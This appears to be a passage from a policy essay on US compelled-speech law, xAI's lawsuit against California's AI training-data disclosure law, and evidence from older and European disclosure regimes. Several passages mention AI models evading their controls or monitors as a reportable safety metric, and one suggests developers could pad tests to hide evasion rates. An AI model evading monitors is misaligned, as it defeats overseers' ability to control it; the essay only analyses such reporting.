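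Some commercial speech gets less protection. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised that losing clients would owe no fee also had to say whether those clients would owe court costs. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects advertising mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving facts out.

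Courts now choose between three main tests:

| Test | Usual use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Laws that compel factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other rules about commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
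| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely |

The Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they were unlicensed, which the court found unjustified and unduly burdensome. For example, an unlicensed centre's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. But the court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial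 products.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Zauderer* covers companies that are not advertising anything. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a case about drug prices, argues that the Supreme Court has used the test only to correct misleading advertisements. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil-society groups, replies that several appeals courts have used it more widely, including for labels that show which country meat comes from and which products contain mercury.

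xAI also argues that silence deserves as much protection as speech. If a state banned drug makers from explaining their prices, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny, so xAI asks why forcing them to explain should be any easier. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology quote an answer from the legal scholar Robert Post, who thinks commercial speech matters because it circulates accurate information, not because it expresses the speaker's autonomy. A ban leaves buyers with less information, while a disclosure rule gives them more. This is convincing for a list of ingredients, which expresses nobody's convictions. It is less convincing when a law makes a company state an opinion.

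### Facts and opinions

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the part of a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they moderated particular types of controversial content. The court thought a company's existing terms of service might count as commercial speech, but the reports would also have forced the company to reveal its views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

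In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The outcome suggests courts may be warier of requiring risk assessments than of requiring facts about a company's own conduct, though that doesn't explain why the court blocked reports on indirect emissions, which are also facts.

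An AI safety law could require developers to publish facts or judgments. How often a model got around its controls is mostly a matter of fact, although someone has to decide what counts as getting around them. The chance that a future model will cause a catastrophe is a matter of judgment, and Perault has warned that forcing companies to give opinions on speculative risks may be unconstitutional. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a developer to publish the estimate it relied on when it released a model. That would be closer to publishing existing terms of service than to writing a new opinion for the state.

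### Oregon's drug prices

*PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) is the most important precedent for xAI's case. An Oregon law makes drug manufacturers tell a state agency how and why they set certain prices. The agency then publishes the information unless it is a confidential trade secret. PhRMA, the manufacturers' trade association, argued that the law compelled speech and took its members' property.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the law. It conceded that the usual definition of commercial speech, which comes from advertising cases, was a poor fit for a report to an agency. But it treated the reports as commercial speech because they contained "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market. It then applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Oregon's aim of narrowing the information gap between manufacturers and buyers. Oregon did not have to produce evidence that such laws lower prices.

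xAI objects that almost any fact about a company could interest some buyer, such as how Hermès chooses who may buy a Birkin bag or how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs. The Ninth Circuit said that consumer curiosity alone does not justify a disclosure law, but xAI sees no difference between curiosity and a wish to be better informed. Courts could partly answer this by asking what buyers would do with the information. A hospital can use a manufacturer's reasons for a price increase when it negotiates, whereas a bank's customer can do little with the bankers' working hours.

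PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear it, as Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports. If they take the case, they could narrow the definition of commercial speech for every disclosure law, including those on AI.

### When a disclosed secret requires payment

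A company that loses on free speech grounds can still argue that forcing it to publish its trade secrets would be a taking of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that whether the government owed compensation for disclosing pesticide data depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto gave the data to the EPA.

Between 1972 and 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted before 1972, when the law gave no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies had notice under the law that the agency could disclose health and safety data. The Supreme Court did not stop the agency from publishing even the data from 1972 to 1978, but left Monsanto to claim compensation.

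On this reasoning, a legislature can avoid many claims by giving notice. If a law says that incident records will become public, a developer can hardly claim that it expected records written afterwards to stay secret. Information that predates the law is a harder case. AB 2013, for example, covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim.

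The *Monsanto* ruling also relied on the fact that, after 1978, the company gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that uses a model only internally is not asking for permission to sell it, so a state would find it harder to describe disclosure as a condition of receiving a benefit. The state might first have to require a licence to train or run such models.

In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the takings claim partly because drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry and should expect new rules. California similarly argues that xAI should have expected more scrutiny even though generative AI was new. xAI answers that Monsanto's industry had also been regulated for decades, and that in 2002 another appeals court protected tobacco companies' secret ingredients even though tobacco was heavily regulated.

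xAI has the better of this exchange for information that it gathered before the law existed, because a company can expect regulation without expecting to lose its secrets. But this matters less for safety findings than for training data. Many safety findings are not trade secrets in the ordinary sense, and a legislature can let developers redact those that are, as California's SB 53 does.

### What AB 2013 requires

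California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain
- what types of data points they contain
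- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected the data
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates

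*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no exemption for small companies, though it exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

Even full compliance with the law may reveal little. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. An illustrator checking whether a model was trained on a particular drawing would find at most a few leads, because the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

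### The refusal of an injunction

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and posted a short summary of its own data the next day. It claimed that fuller compliance would compel it to speak and take its trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was unconstitutionally vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction to block enforcement against it until the case was over. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

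Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request on 4 March 2026, but accepted that xAI could bring the case. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), this was because xAI had shown that it did not want to disclose any more, and California would not rule out taking action against it.

xAI's takings claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract. The company said that differences between developers' datasets could be valuable, but did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal agreed that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But a court can't decide whether publication would destroy a secret until the owner identifies it clearly enough to separate it from what everyone in the industry knows.

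Bernal followed *Stolfi* on speech. A law that makes a company speak directly to the public normally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He thought these summaries probably were commercial, because they tell potential users of a model what they would be getting. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to influence its models' opinions by exposing "biased" data. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this, and noted that the language about bias came from a labour federation that had supported the bill.

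Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny over the more lenient *Zauderer* test. In his order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under the stricter test, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, since evidence might show that the summaries help consumers little or that California demanded more than it needed.

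The vagueness claim failed too. "High-level summary" may be unclear by itself, but the law follows it with a detailed list. xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset", but the company had used the word throughout its own complaint.

The ruling is a modest victory for California. Bernal decided only that xAI had not yet shown it would probably win, and he left most of the factual questions open.

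### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal is only about the temporary injunction, although the judges' choice of test could largely decide the rest of the case.

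The level of scrutiny courts apply matters beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for strict scrutiny could threaten the safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Intermediate scrutiny would still allow such laws but make them easier to challenge. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief for California, thought xAI would probably lose but that the stakes justified the effort.

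In a friend-of-the-court brief for California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the law to an ingredient label and says that professional buyers need the information to avoid breaking copyright and privacy laws. It also cites public health, privacy and child safety, noting that researchers have found images of child abuse in some training datasets. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises another brief, in which AI researchers and two policy groups argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data.

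### Consumers and citizens

California defends AB 2013 almost entirely as a law for consumers. The attorney general says in an appeal brief that the summaries will help people choose between models, and calls them "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). This is a sensible legal strategy because commercial speech gets less First Amendment protection.

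The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes the law's purpose more broadly. In its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it says that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". But the Institute asks for a relaxed test only for laws that circulate accurate information about commercial products or services. It does not ask the court to protect disclosures that would be useful to people only as citizens.

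A consumer wants to know whether a model is reliable enough to use, and can choose another if it isn't. The political-democratic argument for openness is about a decision for citizens. They may want to know whether anyone should be allowed to build such a model, and they can't avoid the danger by choosing a competitor. A law justified only by that argument probably would not get the lenient test.

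Much would depend on what the company had to publish. Suppose a state required developers to report how often models on sale had evaded their controls, and said its only aim was to help voters judge AI policy. The information would still describe a product, and buyers could use it. The Ninth Circuit has held that the lenient test can apply to laws with aims other than preventing deception, so it might accept informing voters as such an aim. But neither *Stolfi* nor the order in xAI's case relied on that aim.

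The argument is much harder to make for a model that nobody outside the company can buy. *Stolfi* was about drugs "available for purchase on the market", and Bernal's reasoning required at least a potential transaction. A state could say that customers may one day buy a later version, or that investors need to know about the danger. If those arguments failed, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The state could still win if it showed that it had to inform the public to prevent a catastrophe and demanded no more disclosure than that required. Helping people vote wisely is a more general aim, and a judge might doubt that it justified this particular disclosure.

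US courts sometimes let the government compel disclosure for citizens' benefit, as in election law. xAI cites *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) as evidence that companies have a right to free speech. In the same case, the Supreme Court upheld rules that made political spenders identify themselves, partly because voters need to know who is trying to persuade them. The court used a test stricter than *Zauderer* but easier to meet than strict scrutiny. A developer could reply that it is not campaigning for anyone, and that those rulings are about how elections work, not about everything that might affect how someone votes.

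Courts may also treat a disclosure law differently if the state, rather than the developer, publishes the information. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. But it suggested that the state could publish the financial reports that fundraisers filed with it. A state could collect incident reports from AI developers and publish the main facts itself. The developer would then not have to deliver the state's chosen message to the public. The First Amendment problem would remain, however, since *Stolfi* treated a report to an agency as compelled speech too.

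These rules give legislators a reason to write disclosure laws to inform buyers, even when they care more about informing voters. Courts may uphold such a law, but it may not cover the internal models that voters can learn about only from the company.

### A legal right to say nothing

In South Africa, a company needs a legal ground to refuse a request from someone who needs its records to protect a right, whereas in the United States the company has a right to stay silent and the state must justify overriding it. Judges in the two countries could therefore decide the same dispute differently even if they agreed on what a developer morally owes.

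The First Amendment does not determine what people ought to say, so a victory for either xAI or California would not settle whether developers owe the public information, such as a summary of their data, when no law requires it.

The cases still help with the moral question because judges have had to explain what is wrong with making someone speak. They worry about forcing people to express beliefs they don't hold or to repeat the government's message. Neither concern has much force when a company has to report accurately what its model did in a test. Judge Forrest's question is harder to dismiss, because people who base a developer's duty on what voters need also have to say where that duty ends. Almost any fact about a company could help somebody decide how to vote.

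## What happened when firms had to disclose

Judges in the compelled-speech cases mostly reasoned about the effects of disclosure without measuring them. Economists and lawyers have studied the effects of older disclosure laws more closely. Their results bear on the disputed claims that disclosure improves conduct or public decisions and that it harms innovation.

Disclosure can affect a company's conduct and the public's decisions independently, so each effect needs its own evidence. Managers may clean up a factory because they fear a bad headline, even if hardly anyone reads the report. Readers may also learn enough to vote or buy differently, even if the company changes nothing. Most studies measure what companies do, but the argument that voters need information depends on what readers do with it.

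### Toxic chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people in one night. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak the next year, as EPA recounts, and in 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of how much of each listed chemical a facility releases each year. The first reports were due in July 1988, and more than 19,000 manufacturers submitted over 74,000, according to EPA (2015).

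The inventory doesn't limit releases, so its supporters credit publicity when releases fall. According to EPA, companies' releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, while the US economy grew by 74%. A total of 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases for 2023. That was 21% less than ten years earlier, although EPA notes little change over the last few of those years.

It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to publicity, because nobody had collected comparable figures before the law and no similar group of factories kept its releases secret. There were also other causes. EPA (2024) attributes most of the decline in the years up to 2022 to metal mines disposing of less waste on land, and the drop in air releases to power stations. Power stations were burning less coal as gas became cheaper, and federal rules had limited their mercury emissions, both of which would have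 reduced releases without any public database.

The figures are also doubtful. They cover only facilities that meet the reporting requirements, and EPA warns that a facility need not report a chemical that stays below the threshold. A factory that cuts its use of a chemical to just under the threshold can therefore remove all its remaining releases of that chemical from the total. The total can also rise because more facilities start reporting. Reported releases rose by 1% in 2022, largely because of natural-gas processing plants, many of which were reporting for the first time.

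Companies may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports suggested that plants weren't reporting accurately.

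The inventory is probably the most popular precedent for AI disclosure, but a pound of lead is the same at every factory, and AI developers have no comparable unit to report. One company may count every attempt by a model to get around its controls, while another may count only the successful ones. A falling total might then mean safer models, a narrower definition or less monitoring. Legislators could fix the definition and require monitoring, which the chemical law largely failed to do. Risk estimates would be harder to standardize because they depend on judgment.

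Some AI findings are also dangerous to publish. A factory's yearly emissions rarely are, but other information about chemical plants can be. Companies must work out the worst accident that could happen at certain plants, and in 1999 Congress worried that terrorists would use these scenarios to choose targets. It kept the most sensitive parts off the internet and let people read them in government reading rooms. The yearly emissions data stayed public. A law on AI could similarly require that what has happened be made public, while restricting access to accounts of how to cause something worse.

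### Tap water in Massachusetts

Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead had a better comparison in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less direct methods, such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and compared how the larger and smaller ones changed once the reports began.

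Having to mail the reports reduced total violations by an estimated 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. This is much stronger evidence than the chemical totals, because a general improvement in water treatment should have helped suppliers of every size. The estimate could still be wrong if something else affected large suppliers at about the same time. The study also covers only one state, and it counts violations, which aren't the same as contaminated water.

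*Sampling Out* (2009), by the same two economists and Katrina Jessoe, found that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples to avoid violations. The rule on coliform bacteria allowed up to 5% of a larger system's monthly samples to test positive. Three positive samples out of 40 is 7.5%, which is a violation. If the supplier takes 20 more samples and all are clean, the rate falls to exactly 5% and the violation disappears, although the water is no better. Suppliers had this incentive before the reports, but having to tell every customer about a violation presumably made it stronger.

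An AI developer could do the same with safety tests. If a law required the developer to publish the percentage of tests in which a model evaded its monitors, the developer could add easy tests until the percentage looked acceptable. A law could prevent this by setting the tests in advance, or by requiring developers to report the number of failures and describe each serious one.

The water study is still encouraging for people who want AI developers to inform the public. Households can't usually choose another water supplier, so the improvement can't have come from customers leaving. People who never use an AI model likewise can't escape its risks by cancelling a subscription. But towns own many water suppliers, and voters can replace the people in charge. Private developers don't face that pressure, so the same kind of report might affect them less.

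### Whether readers decided better

Neither water study shows that customers understood their reports, complained to anyone or voted differently. Fear of what customers might do may have been enough to change the companies' behavior. Research on how readers respond to disclosure is much less encouraging than research on how companies respond.

Investors reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory. Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in 1989 when the EPA first published the data. Home buyers seem to have cared less. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer concluded in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (2003) that reported releases had virtually no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. Buyers may not have read the figures, or may already have known about a nearby factory from the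 smell.

Unlike investors, voters usually have no money at stake and no analysts to read reports for them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. It also cites Archon Fung and colleagues' study of 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosures often fail or even backfire because the information is poor or companies find loopholes.

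Food labels, which both Brandeis and the four senators behind this autumn's AI bill used as a model, can also fail because US regulators seldom check the figures, and readers can't decide well from inaccurate ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that the government has in effect left food labelling to the companies.

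Mandatory reports sometimes give the public facts it could hardly have got otherwise. The EU's Digital Services Act made large online platforms report how many people they employ to moderate content in each language. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, describes the first round, in which 19 platforms took part. The social network X had more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English, but at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch, Italian and Polish.

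A Polish voter can benefit if one journalist or member of parliament reads that report, and disclosure by AI developers would probably work the same way. But the X figures show only that useful information came out, not that anyone used it to make a better decision.

### Innovation in Europe

Some good evidence supports the argument that disclosure discourages research. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (2019), by the economists Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke, examines the publication of company accounts in Europe. European countries make companies above a certain size publish their accounts, but the threshold differs between countries, so the economists could compare industries in which many companies had to publish with industries in which few had to.

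German companies had long been legally required to publish their accounts, but most ignored the requirement. After a reform introduced serious enforcement in 2007, the share of companies that complied rose from roughly a tenth or less to around nine-tenths.

In both comparisons, companies that had to publish their accounts innovated less. Rivals, customers and suppliers can learn from a company's accounts which products are profitable, and this reduces the reward for developing one. Other companies could also learn from the accounts, but this did not make up for the lost innovation. Innovation became concentrated in a few large companies in each industry.

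Industries with many large companies differ from other industries in many ways besides disclosure, which weakens the study. The German reform avoids much of that problem, but a financial crisis began soon afterwards and may have affected some companies more than others. The results also depend on how one measures innovation, since a company can improve a product without recording any research or applying for a patent.

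The finding applies only partly to frontier AI developers. The companies most affected in Europe were private firms near the size threshold, many of which had never shown their accounts to outsiders. Frontier developers are far larger, and Anthropic, as a listed company, already publishes its accounts. More importantly, a safety report contains different information from a set of accounts. A rival could learn little about where the profits are from the number of times a model evaded its controls, although it might learn a lot from a detailed account of a new model's capabilities.

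The concentration of innovation is a stronger warning. If disclosure mainly discourages smaller companies, a badly designed safety law could strengthen the few developers it was meant to restrain. California reduces this risk by exempting smaller developers from most of its requirements. The study also can't show whether less innovation would be bad here, since people who want developers to stop training new models would welcome slower development.

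### Who uses a right to request records

All these studies cover information that companies publish or send to a regulator in a set form. A right to request records differs because its effects depend on who makes the requests. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka examined the request logs of several US agencies that she expected to have many business users. Commercial requesters made more than two-thirds of the requests at agencies including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. Some were companies seeking information about competitors, and others were resellers that obtained government records cheaply and sold them to clients.

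Kwoka chose agencies that regulate or buy from business, so her results don't describe the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security receives most federal requests, mainly from people who want their own immigration files. Request logs also don't show how a record is used after its release, and a reseller's client might be a law firm suing a dangerous manufacturer.

Even so, the agencies Kwoka studied are the best available comparison for a right to request an AI developer's files, because the records that attract commercial requesters are mostly about companies. Rivals and investors would have more money to spend on requests than journalists would, and more to gain from them. Kwoka recommends that agencies publish the types of record that businesses request most often, so that staff have more time for other requesters. For AI developers, this supports requiring standard public reports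 ahead of a general right to make requests.

South Africa tries to keep out purely commercial requests by making people show that they require a company's record to exercise or protect a right. Its experience should be the best evidence of how private companies respond, but reliable figures are scarce. Campaign groups there have published surveys based on requests they filed themselves, and these are more informative about government departments than about companies. The groups also often choose whom to ask and what to ask for because they expect resistance, so their results may exaggerate how often ordinary requesters fail.

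A response rate would be hard to interpret. Silence counts as a refusal, but it may mean that the company is hiding something, that nobody there knows about the law, or that the company doesn't have the record. For a useful survey, researchers would need to send the same well-founded request to a random sample of companies and file a complaint after each refusal.

Van Wyk (2023), in *Constitutionally Guaranteeing Information Flow*, a doctoral thesis by a former co-director of the South African History Archive, concludes that there are good reasons to recognise a constitutional right to information, but that recognition doesn't always achieve its aims and needs continuing support from every branch of government. Van Wyk also argues that a general law on requests is not enough. Other statutes must require specific bodies to publish specific information, as South African law does when it makes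 municipalities post their managers' performance agreements online. If that is true in a country whose constitutional right to information covers private companies, a right to request AI developers' records would be unlikely to achieve much alone.

### What AI developers disclose by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship models. Its 100 indicators cover how each company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

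Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They published more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often didn't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

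The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in the latest edition. Some of the drop comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that this edition was the first to update the original indicators. The edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all finished in the bottom half. But some companies also disclosed less. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and its score fell from 60 to 31. AI21 Labs, which scores well overall, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

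The index gives points for disclosure, whether or not the company behaves well or its statements are true. IBM's 95 doesn't mean its models are safer than Anthropic's. Effort also affects scores a lot. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled them for the other six. Those that wrote their own scored considerably higher. The index also covers only released flagship models, and the ones it scored, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now old.

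Earlier editions offer some evidence that outside pressure can make companies say more. When the researchers first asked for reports in 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but the gain didn't last. Social media companies had followed a similar course. Six technology companies published transparency reports in 2012, and 88 did by 2021. After that, according to Bommasani and colleagues, new voluntary reporting by the major platforms declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency site. Public pressure seems poor at sustaining disclosure once companies have other priorities.

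### Europe's training-data summaries

A legal duty should last longer, and the EU's AI Act is an early test. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content on an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to cover older ones. The Commission could not enforce the duty for the first year, until August 2026.

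Most firms ignored the requirement to publish a summary of their training content. An exhaustive search for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one. Four of the five summaries were good enough to pass, and some came from small open-source teams, so the task was clearly possible. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that the large developers were waiting for someone else to go first. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same public data.

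The number of public summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that grades the summaries, had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law, and contacted developers that had not published a summary. By early December the lab had found 80 summaries, but it listed another 46 models that seemed to need one and had none (*GPAI Training Transparency*).

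The timing suggests that the threat of fines, which can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover, prompted much more disclosure than the duty alone. The counts are only rough evidence, because developers released many new models during the year and the researchers, who had to search obscure pages for summaries, may have missed some early ones.

Quality has improved less than quantity. The lab grades each summary separately for transparency (how clear and complete it is) and usefulness (how far people can use it to protect their rights). The table shows some of its grades in early December.

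| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the Commission may be more lenient. But some omissions are plain. Under the template, developers should name the websites their software has collected data from, and in August the lab found that none had. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not which of its many versions. An author can't tell from such a summary whether a developer copied a particular website.

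Even a complete summary might not tell authors whether a specific work is in the training data. Shen and colleagues argue that authors need a way to ask, which no current law gives them. The researchers found the same gap under California's AB 2013. Anthropic's summary was the most detailed, while Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, but neither these nor OpenAI's was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

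Most of the evidence so far is about whether developers publish summaries, and hardly any is about the effects. Nobody has shown that a developer changed how it collects data because of a summary, or that a customer, author or voter made a better decision after reading one. The duty to publish may be too new for such effects to have appeared.

The experience is still a warning for safety laws. A developer already knows which datasets it used, so it can write a training-data summary mostly by copying out facts. A safety report requires harder judgments, such as how close a model came to causing serious harm, and leaves more room for vague answers. Outsiders would also find those answers harder to check, especially if the model is used only inside the company.

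Developers have a reason to be vague about training data, because a precise summary could become evidence in a copyright suit. Shen and colleagues point out that ignoring California's law may cost less than the lawsuits that full compliance could invite, since the state can seek at most $2,500 per violation. Developers have a similar reason to be vague in incident reports, because plaintiffs can read those too. California is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.
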